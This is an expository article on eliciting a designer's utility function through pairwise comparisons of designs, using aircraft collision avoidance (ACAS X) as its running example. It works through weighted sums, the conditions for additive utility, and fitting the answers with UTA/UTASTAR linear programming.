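# Eliciting a designer's utility function by pairwise comparisons when a safety system must trade off several metrics

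## Why several safety metrics need one utility function

Preference elicitation methods infer what a person values from the choices that person makes. Engineers use them when they must judge a system on several metrics but the software that searches for the best design can only maximise one number. One such system is an aircraft collision avoidance system, which watches the traffic around an aircraft and instructs the pilot to climb or descend if a collision threatens. It is the last layer of protection, after airspace design and air traffic control.

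The system has to act before anyone knows how the encounter will end. Alerting earlier prevents more collisions but also interrupts more flights that would have passed each other safely. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, note that needless alerts may distract pilots and lead them to distrust the system's advice, which protects people only if pilots follow it. TCAS, which large airliners have carried since the 1990s, has produced a high rate of needless alerts as traffic has grown denser. Its successor, ACAS X, takes its logic from an optimisation that penalises collisions heavily and alerts lightly, so engineers can shift the balance by changing the penalties. Lepird (2015), in the MIT master's thesis *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, points out that tuning the system on near-collisions alone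 would make it alert pilots too often to be useful.

### Designs, metrics and the Pareto front

A *design* is one complete setting of the system. A *metric* is a measured quantity that people use to judge a design, such as the rate of collisions or alerts. Only the metric values matter when choosing between designs. The *expert* is whoever judges the designs, whether a designer, regulator or pilot.

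Four invented designs are enough to show how the methods work. Each design has a score from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) on two metrics, collision risk and needless alerts.

| Design | Collision risk | Needless alerts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.1 | 1.0 |

D alerts constantly and lets few collisions through, while C rarely alerts and lets many through. No design in the table beats another on both metrics. A fifth design at (0.6, 0.5) would be worse than B on both, so the team could discard it without consulting anyone. All four designs in the table are on the *Pareto front*, the set of designs for which no available alternative is better on one metric without being worse on another.

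Between designs on the front the measurements give no verdict, and somebody has to say how much extra alerting a reduction in risk is worth. A *utility function* records that judgement as a rule that gives each design one number, higher for designs the expert prefers. The simplest version is a weighted sum:

utility = −[w × risk + (1 − w) × alerts]

The minus sign is there because lower values are better on both metrics. The number w, between 0 and 1, is the *weight* on risk, and 1 − w is the weight on alerts.

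### Methods that avoid a utility function

A designer who would rather not write down such a rule has other options, and each has its own price.

The first is to map the whole Pareto front and let the expert pick from it. Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev (2016), in *Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods*, class this among the "a posteriori" methods, in which the expert expresses preferences only after the computation. Nobody has to state a preference about designs that do not exist yet, but the number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of metrics. With two metrics the front is a curve, and ten points might cover it tolerably. With three it is a surface and needs about a hundred points for the same spacing. With twelve, the number that the ACAS X team measured, it needs about 10¹¹. Lepird gives this growth as a reason why mapping can be impractical, and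 Huber, Rojas Gonzalez and Astudillo (2025), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for decision support in multi-objective optimization*, make the same observation about multi-metric problems in general. Even with few metrics, an accurate front can take too much computation, according to *User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2025).

Slow simulations make this worse. Evaluating one ACAS X design took 20 to 25 minutes on a large computing grid, and Lepird estimates that a genetic algorithm (a search that breeds new designs from the better old ones) with a modest population of 100 would have taken nearly three months to run 50 generations. At that speed, a team can evaluate only a sparse sample of the front. Ungredda, Marchi and colleagues (2021), in *One Step Preference Elicitation in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, warn that such a sample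 is unlikely to contain the expert's true favourite, even if every design in it is Pareto optimal.

Mapping works when there are few metrics and evaluation is quick. Lepird used it on the component of ACAS X that issues traffic alerts, which warn a pilot of nearby aircraft before any instruction to manoeuvre. He found a flaw in the alerting logic from the map. After he corrected it, the component gave about 14% fewer traffic alerts than TCAS in simulation, with the same number of manoeuvre instructions that surprised the pilot. He could not have done this for the whole system because each evaluation was slow.

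*Goal programming* selects a single design. The designer names an ideal point, a set of metric values that would be perfect, and the optimiser looks for the design closest to it. The designer chooses both the ideal point and how to measure distance, and the second choice is more likely to mislead. If the ideal point combines the best value that any of the four designs achieves on each metric, it is (0.1, 0.1). By ordinary straight-line distance, B is the nearest design at 0.50, with C and A both at about 0.70. If a unit of risk counts as twice as long as a unit of alerts, A becomes the nearest at 0.73, with B at 0.85. The nearest design changes even though the designs themselves do not, because the designer has in effect chosen a weight by doubling the risk axis.

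The *ε-constraint method* sets a limit on every metric but one and optimises the remaining one. Engineers and regulators often think in limits already, so this feels natural. Suppose the limit on alerts is 0.5. A and D fail it, and B has the lower risk of the two designs that remain. At a limit of 0.8 the answer is A, but at 0.79 it is B again, so lowering the limit by 0.01 raises the risk from 0.2 to 0.5. At 0.05 no design qualifies. A designer can rerun the method with many different limits to trace out the front, which is why Miettinen and colleagues list it with the a posteriori methods, but this again takes the effort of mapping the front. To use the method only once, the designer must know the right limits beforehand. Lepird reports that the ACAS X team often did not know at the outset which limits would be appropriate, and it was no clearer what ideal point or distance goal programming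 should use.

### Why weights are hard to state

A utility function states explicitly how much of one metric the team would trade for another, and it lets the team use any ordinary single-objective optimiser. Somebody still has to supply the weights, w. Experts will readily agree that a collision is worse than a needless alert, but that doesn't determine how much worse. Lepird observes that many values of w may look appropriate yet produce drastically different results from the optimiser.

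The table gives the utility of the four designs at four values of w, with the best design at each value in bold.

| Weight on risk, w | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.560 | −0.440 | **−0.380** | −0.640 |
| 0.55 | −0.470 | **−0.455** | −0.485 | −0.505 |
| 0.60 | **−0.440** | −0.460 | −0.520 | −0.460 |
| 0.70 | −0.380 | −0.470 | −0.590 | **−0.370** |

Design C is best if w is below 1/2, B if w is between 1/2 and 4/7 (about 0.57), A if w is between 4/7 and 2/3, and D if w is above 2/3. Even if a designer can place w within 0.1 of 0.6, three of the four designs (B, A and D) could still be best.

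A weight also depends on how the team scaled the metrics, which makes intuition about it unreliable. Suppose the engineers double the worst alert rate on their scale. Every alert score then halves, and the expert would have to change w from 0.6 to 3/7, or about 0.43, to express the same judgement. So even an expert who is sure that risk matters more than alerts can't tell from that alone whether w should be above one half. Huber and colleagues also remark that decision-makers often know little about the trade-offs before the optimisation starts.

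In a *pairwise query*, the expert sees two designs and says which one they prefer, sometimes with "indifferent" as a permitted answer, instead of stating a weight. *User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* treats it as well established that people find it easier to compare options than to put numerical values on their preferences. Lepird, relying on earlier research, likewise describes a comparison as a minimal cognitive burden. This is plausible when each design has two metrics. With twelve metrics, the expert has to take in twenty-four numbers before answering, which is a good deal harder, though the question is still about concrete designs and their measured behaviour.

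### What one answer establishes

Suppose the expert sees A and B and prefers A. If the weighted sum describes this expert correctly, the weighted total of bad things must be smaller for A:

0.2w + 0.8(1 − w) < 0.5w + 0.4(1 − w)

Collecting the terms gives 0.4(1 − w) < 0.3w, so w > 4/7. Moving from B to A removes 0.3 of risk and adds 0.4 of alerts, so an expert who prefers A must consider a unit of risk more than 4/3 times as bad as a unit of alerts, though the expert never had to state that ratio. The opposite answer would have put w below 4/7, and "indifferent" would have put it at or near 4/7.

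From these comparisons, the team learns only how an expert ranks the designs. An expert whose w is 0.58 finds A slightly better than B (the utilities differ by 0.006), and one whose w is 0.95 finds it far better (0.265), but both give the same answer. More comparisons cannot recover an absolute scale, because doubling every utility or adding ten to each leaves the ranking, and therefore every answer, unchanged. Only the ratio of the weights affects the answers, so making the weights sum to 1 is a convention for choosing one of many equivalent sets.

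Comparisons can determine the ratio quite precisely because each pair can give a different bound on it. An expert who prefers A to both B and D has a w between 4/7 and 2/3. These bounds come from the designs and the assumption that utility is a weighted sum, so the expert doesn't have to give any numbers.

Questions that involve chance can reveal more about the expert's utilities. In a *standard gamble*, the expert chooses between one outcome for certain and another with, say, a 50% probability, and the answers can determine the ratio between two utilities. Lepird notes that such questions are harder to answer, so the replies are likely to be noisier. He used plain comparisons for ACAS X, in work also published as a journal article, *Bayesian Preference Elicitation for Multiobjective Engineering Design Optimization* (Lepird, Owen and Kochenderfer, 2015).

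### The four steps of an elicitation

Methods that learn a utility function from comparisons differ a great deal in their mathematics, but they share a procedure:

1. Assume a form for the utility function, with some part of it unknown. In the example the form is the weighted sum and the unknown is w.
2. Show the expert two designs and record the answer.
3. Update the estimate of the unknown part in the light of the answer.
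4. Choose the next pair to show, or stop.

The procedure does not specify how to represent what the team knows so far. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) keeps the set of all utility functions that agree with the answers and removes those that conflict with each new one. The same reasoning gave w > 4/7. The method explicitly assumes that the expert has one true utility function and makes no errors. Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, instead use a probability distribution over the unknown weights, so a mistaken answer shifts the estimate without ruling out the true weights. Huber and colleagues also allow for mistakes, and in the first step they use a flexible statistical model instead of a fixed formula.

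The assumption of one true utility function can be doubted even when the expert makes no errors. Miettinen and colleagues stress that people learn about the problem and their own preferences while they answer, and may change their minds. A careful expert's early answer can therefore conflict with a later one.

The fourth step matters because an expert's patience is limited and some questions are wasted. Once the expert has preferred A to B, w must be above 4/7. Asking about B and C then adds nothing, because B beats C whenever w is above 1/2. Asking about A and D is useful because the answer depends on whether w exceeds 2/3. If the expert chooses A, then A is the best of the four designs for every remaining value of w, and the team can stop without narrowing w further.

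The team can stop asking questions as long as these four designs are the only candidates. Suppose the optimiser then finds a new design at (0.15, 0.88), a little safer than A and a little noisier. The expert would prefer it to A only if w is above 8/13, or about 0.62. The expert's answers so far allow values of w on both sides of that threshold, so the team would have to ask again.

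## What form the utility function should take

A single answer, A over B, placed w above 4/7 because the example assumed that utility is a weighted sum. Under a different assumption, the same answer could lead to a different design. The team therefore has to choose the form of the utility function before asking the experts any questions, and each form suits only experts whose preferences meet certain conditions.

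### When a utility function exists

For a finite list of designs, an expert has a utility function if their preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are *complete* if, for any two designs, the expert either prefers one or is indifferent. They are *transitive* if an expert who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z, and likewise for indifference. The team can then build a utility function by setting each design's utility to the number of designs the expert ranks below it. An expert who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no utility function, because A's utility would have to be larger than itself.

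Completeness is a demanding assumption because an expert who cannot rank two options is not necessarily indifferent between them. Suppose an expert cannot choose between B and C. The engineers then find a slightly quieter version of C, which the expert prefers to C but still cannot rank against B. If the team records "I can't say" as "indifferent", no utility function fits the records, because B would need the same utility as both versions of C even though the expert prefers the quieter one.

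When the designs form a continuum, the preferences must also be *continuous*: if the expert prefers X to Y, designs close enough to X must also beat Y. An expert breaks this condition by accepting any increase in alerts for even a tiny reduction in collision risk, and considering alerts only to break ties. These preferences are complete and transitive, but no utility function represents them. Each level of risk would need its own interval of utility values, and the number line cannot hold a separate interval for every level in a continuum. This problem does not arise with only four designs, where any w above 2/3 puts D first, as this expert would.

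### When utility is a sum over the metrics

Existence alone gives an optimiser little to work with, because the function could have any shape. Most methods assume an *additive* form:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

Each uᵢ is a *marginal utility function*, which depends on one metric alone. The weighted sum is the special case in which every uᵢ is a straight line.

The additive form requires *mutual preferential independence*, which means that the expert's trade-offs among any group of metrics do not depend on the levels of the others. With three or more metrics, an additive function exists if and only if this condition holds. Smith and Dyer (2021) state this result in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* and trace it to the economist Gerard Debreu and to a textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa.

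A safety system can easily violate this condition. A third metric might be the rate of reversals, which are instructions that contradict the previous one, such as "climb" five seconds after "descend". Lepird notes that reversals can undermine pilots' faith in the system, and ACAS X penalizes them especially harshly. An expert might compare the scores of A and B at two levels of reversals. With few reversals, pilots trust the system and can tolerate needless alerts, so the expert prefers A for its lower risk. With many reversals, pilots already distrust the system, and the expert prefers B for fear that more needless alerts will make them ignore it altogether.

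No additive function fits both answers, even if its marginal functions are nonlinear. The two designs in each comparison have the same reversal rate, so the reversal term cancels. Both comparisons then reduce to u₁(0.2) + u₂(0.8) for A against u₁(0.5) + u₂(0.4) for B, and the first sum can't be both larger and smaller than the second.

The team may be able to choose better metrics instead. Smith and Dyer mention redefining the attributes as a remedy when a related independence condition fails. Here the engineers could measure how often pilots follow an instruction, which is the expert's real concern. They would then need a believable model of how pilots lose trust.

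With only two metrics, preferential independence requires little more than that fewer alerts are better at every level of risk. Smith and Dyer note that an additive function then needs a further condition, called *corresponding tradeoffs*. Roughly, the expert's exchange rates at three corners of a rectangle of designs must determine the rate at the fourth. Suppose one unit of risk is worth 2 units of alerts when both metrics are low, 4 when only risk is high, and 1 when only alerts are high. When both are high, it must be worth 4 × 1 / 2 = 2. *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 2013, reprinted from 1960) relies on a geometric result about three families of parallel lines in a plane. In the two-metric case, the families are the lines of equal risk, the lines of equal alerts and the expert's indifference curves. Preferences are additive if stretching the two axes can make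 the lines within each family straight and parallel.

### The weighted sum and its scales

A weighted sum of n metrics has n − 1 free weights if the weights must sum to 1, so the twelve metrics of ACAS X require eleven numbers. But with a weighted sum, the exchange rate between any two metrics must be the same whatever values the metrics take.

In Smith and Dyer's standard form, every marginal function runs from 0 at the metric's worst level to 1 at its best, so a weight is the value of moving that metric from one end of its range to the other. This is why a weight depends on the scale: a wider range makes the move bigger, so the weight has to grow. If the engineers divide all scores on risk by c, the same preferences require a new weight

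w′ = cw / (cw + 1 − w)

Suppose w is 0.6 and the engineers extend the risk scale so that a score of 1 stands for a risk four times as high as before. Every risk score then falls to a quarter of its old value, and w′ is 2.4/2.8 = 6/7, or about 0.857.

| Design | Risk on new scale | Alerts | Utility, old scale, w = 0.6 | Utility, new scale, w = 0.6 | Utility, new scale, w = 6/7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
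| A | 0.05 | 0.8 | **−0.440** | −0.350 | **−0.157** |
| B | 0.125 | 0.4 | −0.460 | −0.235 | −0.164 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.520 | **−0.160** | −0.186 |
| D | 0.025 | 1.0 | −0.460 | −0.415 | −0.164 |

Keeping the old weight moves the choice from A to C, the most dangerous of the four designs. With the corrected weight, each utility is the old one divided by 2.8, so the ranking doesn't change. The correction is simple arithmetic for an engineer, but experts who state weights directly often fail to make it.

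### Measuring error as an angle

Write the weights as a vector p and turn every metric so that higher is better, which gives a design x the utility p·x. Since only the ratio of the weights affects the answers, the vectors (0.6, 0.4) and (3, 2) are equivalent, although they lie 2.9 apart. Distance between vectors is thus a poor measure of how well a method has learned someone's preferences. Lepird uses the *error angle* between the estimate p̂ and the true vector p:

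t = arccos( p̂·p / (|p̂| |p|) )

The angle between (0.6, 0.4) and (3, 2) is zero. If the true weights are (0.6, 0.4) and the estimate is (0.5, 0.5), the angle is 11.3 degrees.

In one idealised case, the lost utility depends only on the angle t between p and its estimate p̂. Suppose the possible designs fill a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, and p and p̂ both have length 1. The best design is the point p, with utility p·p = 1. An optimiser that uses the estimate picks the point p̂ instead, which has a true utility of p·p̂ = cos t, so the loss is 1 − cos t. This loss is 0.004 for an error of 5 degrees, 0.06 for 20 degrees and 0.29 for 45 degrees. For small angles, halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter.

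Real sets of designs are rarely so smooth. With the four designs on their original scale and a true w of 0.6, an estimate can be off by up to 3 degrees towards alerts or 7 degrees towards risk and still lead to A, with no loss. Slightly larger errors in either direction lead to B or D and a loss of 0.02. Once the estimate is more than 11.3 degrees off towards alerts, the choice becomes C and the loss rises to 0.08.

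The angle also changes with the scales. Using a weight of 0.5 when the correct weight is 0.6 gives an error of 11.3 degrees on the original scales. On the extended risk scale, the same two sets of preferences have weights of 0.8 and 0.857, and the angle between them is only 4.6 degrees. Error angles from two methods are comparable only if both methods used the same scaling.

### Designs that no weighted sum can select

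Perfectly estimated weights still leave some designs out of reach. Consider three new designs, again with lower scores better:

| Design | Collision risk | Needless alerts |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Q | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| R | 0.9 | 0.1 |

P, Q and R are all on the Pareto front, but Q lies in a dent in the front. The midpoint between P and R is (0.5, 0.5), which would beat Q on both metrics if such a design existed. For any w, the weighted total of bad things is 0.55 for Q, while the totals for P and R average 0.5. At least one of P and R must therefore have a total of 0.5 or less, so Q always loses to one of them.

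An expert may still want Q because both extremes are unacceptable. Under a weighted sum, preferring Q to P implies that w is below 0.4375, and preferring Q to R implies that w is above 0.5625. The expert's preferences are consistent, but a team that assumes a weighted sum will see a contradiction and may attribute it to carelessness.

Rejecting Q, as the weighted sum does, is right only if different aircraft can carry different logics. If half the fleet carried P and the other half R, the average rates would be (0.5, 0.5), and anyone who cares only about those averages should prefer the mixture to Q. A team that has to certify a single logic for every aircraft can't use a mixture. Lepird reports that the relation between the ACAS X penalties and the system's performance is highly non-convex, so the front may have dents.

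### Curved marginal functions

A curved additive function can select Q. Squaring each score before weighting, with w at 0.5, gives totals of 0.41 for P and R and 0.3025 for Q. Squaring makes each further step towards the bad end of a metric worse than the last. This might suit alerts, if pilots tolerate a few needless ones but stop listening when there are many.

Curved marginal functions add parameters. If each of the n metrics gets a function made of four straight segments, there are 4n − 1 free parameters, or 47 for twelve metrics. A simpler family with one weight and one exponent per metric has 2n − 1, or 23. The exchange rate between two metrics can now vary with their levels, but it still cannot depend on the level of a third metric.

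Asking about one metric at a time can give the wrong curves. An analyst might ask, for example, which alert rate gives half the improvement of going from the worst rate to the best. Smith and Dyer illustrate the problem with an example from health. Their decision-maker values a life at quality × √years × a term for consumption. Asked for the midpoint of quality between 0.2 and 1, this person would naturally say 0.6. The correct midpoint for an additive function is 0.447, because the valuation becomes additive only after taking logarithms.

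The error can reverse a ranking. With consumption fixed, fifty years at quality 0.2 have a true value of 1.41, compared with 1.0 for one year in perfect health. But if an analyst builds an additive function from the naive midpoints and weights quality and years equally, the single year ranks higher, by 1.14 to 1.

Asking about midpoints assumes that the expert can compare the sizes of two improvements, and that an improvement in one metric is worth the same whatever the values of the other metrics. Smith and Dyer call the second assumption *difference independence*. Some theorists doubt that the first makes sense, because no choice a person could face would show which of two improvements is bigger. Dyer replies that people make such judgements willingly. Comparing whole designs avoids this dispute because each answer is an actual choice involving several metrics. If preferences are additive,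 these choices alone determine each metric's utility curve, up to a common scale and an arbitrary constant for each curve.

### Sure outcomes and gambles

All of this concerns designs whose metric values are known. Decision analysts call a function that ranks known outcomes a *value function*, and Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, confirms that a value function is sufficient when nothing is uncertain. Decision analysts reserve "utility function" for a function whose expected value ranks gambles, also known as a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. Engineers who work with plain comparisons, including Lepird, use "utility function" for value functions too.

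Comparing designs whose outcomes are certain cannot reveal a person's attitude to risk. Suppose L is the weighted total of bad things, and one expert has the utility −L and another −L². Both rank such designs in the same order. But if they must choose between a certain L of 0.55 and an even chance of 0.2 or 0.8, the first expert takes the gamble, because its expected utility is −0.5 against −0.55 for the certain outcome. The second refuses it, because its expected utility is −0.34 against −0.3025.

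Collision risk complicates this because it is itself a probability. A design with collision probability p per encounter is already a gamble between a collision and no collision. Its expected utility is reduced by p times the badness of a collision, so the marginal function for p should be a straight line, assuming that alerts are equally unwelcome whether or not a collision follows. An expert who accepts more alerts to reduce p is then answering something close to a standard gamble question, and the answer does measure how bad alerts are compared with a collision.

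An expert may nonetheless have a good reason for a curve. Over 1,000 independent encounters, a p of 0.002 means two expected collisions and a p of 0.001 means one. But an expert who mainly wants to avoid having any collision at all cares about the probability of at least one, which is 0.86 in the first case and 0.63 in the second. For this expert, going from 0.002 to 0.001 is worth much less than going from 0.001 to zero.

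Simulations might leave the collision probability p uncertain, with equal odds that it is 0.001 or 0.003. An expert who counts only expected collisions will treat this as a certain 0.002, while another might accept much worse results on other metrics to be sure of 0.002. Both could give the same answers whenever the team shows them designs with a single figure for p. If the choice of design depends on this kind of uncertainty, the team has to ask about gambles directly.

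An additive function over gambles also needs a stronger condition. Boutilier (2014), in *2534 Lecture 3*, a set of slides on utility elicitation, gives it as follows: the expert must be indifferent between any two gambles that give each metric, taken alone, the same probabilities. Consider an even chance of "low risk, few alerts" or "high risk, many alerts", and an even chance of "low risk, many alerts" or "high risk, few alerts". Each metric has a 50% chance of being good in both gambles. If the expert is indifferent, the two expected utilities are equal, and rearranging gives

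u(high, many) = u(high, few) + u(low, many) − u(low, few)

With an additive utility function, the utility of having both problems follows from the utilities of having each one alone. An expert who dreads a system that fails on both counts will prefer the second gamble, and no additive function fits that preference.

### Functions with interactions

Keeney (1971), in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, introduced a weaker condition, *utility independence*. A metric has this property if the expert's preferences between gambles on it, with the other metrics held fixed, do not depend on where they are held. If every group of metrics has this property, the utility function is either additive or *multiplicative*:

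1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ)

Here each uᵢ runs from 0 to 1, the kᵢ are scaling constants, and requiring u to be 1 when every metric is at its best determines K. If the uᵢ are linear, the function has n free parameters, one more than a weighted sum. With two metrics, a negative K describes an expert who especially wants to avoid doing badly on both at once.

For plain comparisons, however, the multiplicative form expresses nothing that curved additive functions could not. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and leaves the ranking of sure designs unchanged. It therefore cannot describe the expert whose view of alerts depends on reversals. That takes a function in which two metrics share a term:

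u = −[0.5 × risk + 0.2 × alerts + w₃ × reversals + 0.4 × alerts × reversals]

When A and B have the same reversal rate r, A gains 0.15 from its lower risk and loses 0.08 + 0.16r from its extra alerts. A therefore scores higher than B when r is below about 0.44 and lower when r is above that, as the expert wanted. With twelve metrics, including a product term for every pair adds 66 parameters, bringing the total to 77 free parameters.

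Boutilier presents a more general version, *generalised additive* utility, which sums functions of overlapping groups of metrics. In his example, a car's utility is one function of colour and doors plus another of doors and power. Because both parts depend on the doors, a total of 10 for a red two-door car could split into 6 and 4 or into 9 and 1, so an analyst can't assess either part in isolation.

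The *Choquet integral* makes the weights depend on which metrics score well. Reversing the scores so that higher is better gives A 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for quiet. With two metrics, the integral is the lower score plus a fraction of the gap between the scores, and the fraction depends on which metric scores higher. If the fraction is 0.5 when safety scores higher and 0.3 when quiet does, A gets 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.50, B gets 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.53, C gets 0.41 and D gets 0.45. The balanced design B scores highest because the two fractions add up to less than 1, which penalises lopsided designs. If they added up to 1, the integral would be an ordinary weighted sum.

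A full Choquet integral over n metrics needs 2ⁿ − 2 numbers, one for almost every group of metrics. It also requires the team to say when a safety score is "higher" than a quietness score. If the engineers extend one scale, the order of the scores can change, and it may be impossible to restore the old ranking by adjusting the weights.

| Form | Free numbers for n metrics | For n = 12 | What it cannot express about sure designs |
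|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | n − 1 | 11 | Exchange rates that vary; a preference for a design in a dent |
| Additive, four segments per metric | 4n − 1 | 47 | Trade-offs that a third metric shifts |
| Multiplicative, straight uᵢ | n | 12 | Trade-offs that a third metric shifts |
| Weighted sum plus all pairwise products | n(n + 1)/2 − 1 | 77 | Interactions that need three or more metrics at once |
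| Full Choquet integral | 2ⁿ − 2 | 4,094 | Exchange rates that vary while the order of the scores stays the same |

Alternatives include the form built around target values that the ACAS X team used and a Gaussian process, which has no fixed formula. Lepird describes the choice as a trade-off between a model rich enough to explain the expert's decisions and one simple enough to infer from them. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so twenty answers cannot determine 4,094 numbers, or even 47 with much precision.

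A team can test whether it needs interaction terms before adding them. Smith and Dyer advise analysts to check whether trade-offs between two attributes depend on the levels of the others. For the collision avoidance system, the team can ask the expert to choose between A and B twice, once with few reversals and once with many. If the preference switches and the expert stands by both answers, the team can rule out every additive function after two questions.

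## Fitting the answers with linear programming

Once the team has chosen a form for the utility function, it needs a way to turn the experts' answers into weights. Many elicitation methods use *linear programming*, which finds the smallest or largest value of a linear expression whose unknowns must satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Each expert's answer can be written as a linear inequality in the weights, and solvers handle even large problems quickly.

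### From answers to inequalities

If the utility of a design x is p·x, an expert who prefers x to y implies that p·(x − y) > 0. The team knows the metric values in x and y, so this is a linear inequality in the weights p. It cuts the space of possible weight vectors in two and rules out one side.

The weight vectors that agree with all of the expert's answers form a *polyhedron*, a region with flat faces. With two metrics, the polyhedron is an interval. For example, the answers "A over B" and "A over D" restrict w to the interval from 4/7 to 2/3.

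An answer such as "B over C" would not change this interval. *Incremental Constraint-Based Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Functions* (Le and Haddawy, 1998) gives a general test for such cases. Each answer can be read as a trade. By preferring A to B, the expert accepts 0.4 more alerts in return for 0.3 less risk. Going from C to B also reduces risk by 0.3 but adds only 0.3 to alerts, so the expert must accept that trade too. A new preference follows from the old ones if its trade is a sum of trades the expert has already accepted, each multiplied by a positive number. "Fewer alerts are better" also counts as an accepted trade.

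This method works if the utility function is linear in the unknown numbers, even if it isn't linear in the metrics. Le and Haddawy's function, which includes products of several metrics, qualifies, and so does the earlier function with a term for alerts × reversals, because each unknown coefficient multiplies a quantity that the engineers have measured. Linear programming can't directly fit a function with an unknown exponent for each metric, because the function isn't linear in those exponents.

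### UTA and UTASTAR

The best-known method of this kind is UTA, short for *utilité additive*. Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos introduced it in *Assessing a set of additive utility functions for multicriteria decision-making* (1982). The expert ranks a small set of designs, with ties allowed, and the method looks for an additive utility function that reproduces the ranking.

UTA divides the range of each metric into equal segments and makes the marginal utility function a straight line within each segment. The unknowns are then the gains in utility from one end of each segment to the other. Suppose the team uses two segments for each metric in the example. Let r₁ be the gain from cutting the risk score from 1 to 0.5, and r₂ the gain from cutting it from 0.5 to 0. Let a₁ and a₂ be the same for alerts. Interpolating along the segments gives each design a utility:

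| Design | Risk, alerts | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.8 | r₁ + 0.6r₂ + 0.4a₁ |
| B | 0.5, 0.4 | r₁ + a₁ + 0.2a₂ |
| C | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.4r₁ + a₁ + 0.8a₂ |
| D | 0.1, 1.0 | r₁ + 0.8r₂ |

None of the four gains may be negative, since an improvement in a metric should never lower the utility. The gains must also sum to 1, so that a design with the worst score on both metrics has utility 0 and a perfect design has utility 1. Without this *normalisation*, the solver could set every gain to zero and make all the designs tie.

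For each pair of neighbours in the ranking, the better design must have the higher utility. Linear programs can't handle strict inequalities, so UTA requires a small margin δ between the two. If the expert ranks A just above B, the condition is

0.6r₂ − 0.6a₁ − 0.2a₂ ≥ δ

There may be no set of gains that satisfies every condition. UTA therefore adds an error term to the utility of each design, called *slack*, and chooses the gains that make the total slack as small as possible. The original method could only raise a design's utility. In 1985 Siskos and Yannacopoulos published an improved version, UTASTAR, with two slack variables for each design, σ⁺ to raise its utility and σ⁻ to lower it:

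minimise the sum of σ⁺(x) + σ⁻(x) over all ranked designs x

subject to U(x) + σ⁺(x) − σ⁻(x) ≥ U(y) + σ⁺(y) − σ⁻(y) + δ whenever x ranks just above y

Here U is the utility from the marginal functions, and every slack variable is zero or more. For a tie, the two sides must be equal and δ is omitted. Some authors swap σ⁺ and σ⁻, which doesn't change the result.

UTASTAR's second slack variable can lead it to different weights than UTA derives from the same ranking. Suppose an expert ranks the designs C, A, B, D, and the team uses one straight segment per metric, which makes the utility a weighted sum. Ranking C over A requires w to be below 7/13 (about 0.538), and ranking A over B requires it to be above 4/7 (about 0.571), so no weight fits. If δ is negligible, UTASTAR gives w = 7/13, where A and C tie and lowering B's score by 0.023 removes the conflict. UTA can't lower B's score, so at that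 weight it would have to raise both A and C, for a total error of 0.046. It therefore gives w = 4/7, where it only has to raise C, by 0.043.

According to *Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008), if the minimum total slack is zero, at least one utility function of the chosen form reproduces the ranking. If the minimum is positive, none does, and the team can add segments, ask the expert to revise the ranking, or look for a function that comes close. A working-paper version of the article (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2005) also lists the simpler option of accepting the imperfect function.

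Adding segments makes it possible to fit the answers of the expert who preferred design Q, in the dent of the Pareto front, to both P and R. With two segments per metric, setting r₁ = a₁ = 0.4 and r₂ = a₂ = 0.1 gives Q a utility of 0.72 and P and R 0.56 each, so the fit needs no slack.

### The strictly linear version

With twelve metrics and only a few dozen answers, the team may prefer a weighted sum, which has far fewer unknowns. If the expert has compared pairs of designs instead of ranking them, the program becomes:

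minimise the sum of the slacks sₖ over all answers k

subject to p·(xₖ − yₖ) + sₖ ≥ δ for each answer "xₖ over yₖ"

|p·(xₖ − yₖ)| ≤ sₖ for each answer "indifferent"

with every weight and slack zero or more, and the weights summing to 1

The condition for indifference stands for two linear inequalities, one for each sign. In the linear program in Lepird's thesis, the inequality for a strict preference is reversed. The program would therefore favor weights that contradict the expert's answers, and the inequality conflicts with his later statement that preferring x to y means p·x > p·y. His version of UTASTAR has the correct inequality, but he orders the scores on each metric from best to worst and then makes utility rise along that order, which gives the worst score the highest utility. Ordering them from worst to best corrects this.

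The program above also attaches slack to answers, while UTASTAR and Lepird's linear program attach it to designs. The difference matters if the answers form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Adjusting the designs' utilities can't satisfy all three answers, because A's adjusted utility would have to be higher than itself. With slack on each answer, the program always has a solution. Cycles don't arise in UTA because it fits a ranking instead of pairwise answers.

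Suppose the expert gives these three answers and also prefers A to D. The table sets δ to zero to keep the numbers simple.

| Answer | Inequality | Condition on w | Slack at w = 7/13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.7w − 0.4 > 0 | above 4/7 | 0.023 |
| B over C | 0.6w − 0.3 > 0 | above 1/2 | 0 |
| A over D | 0.2 − 0.3w > 0 | below 2/3 | 0 |
| C over A | 0.7 − 1.3w > 0 | below 7/13 | 0 |

The fourth answer conflicts with the first, so no weight fits all four. Minimising the total slack gives w = 7/13. Lowering w would increase the slack on "A over B". Raising w by 0.01 would reduce that slack by 0.007 but increase the slack on "C over A" by 0.013.

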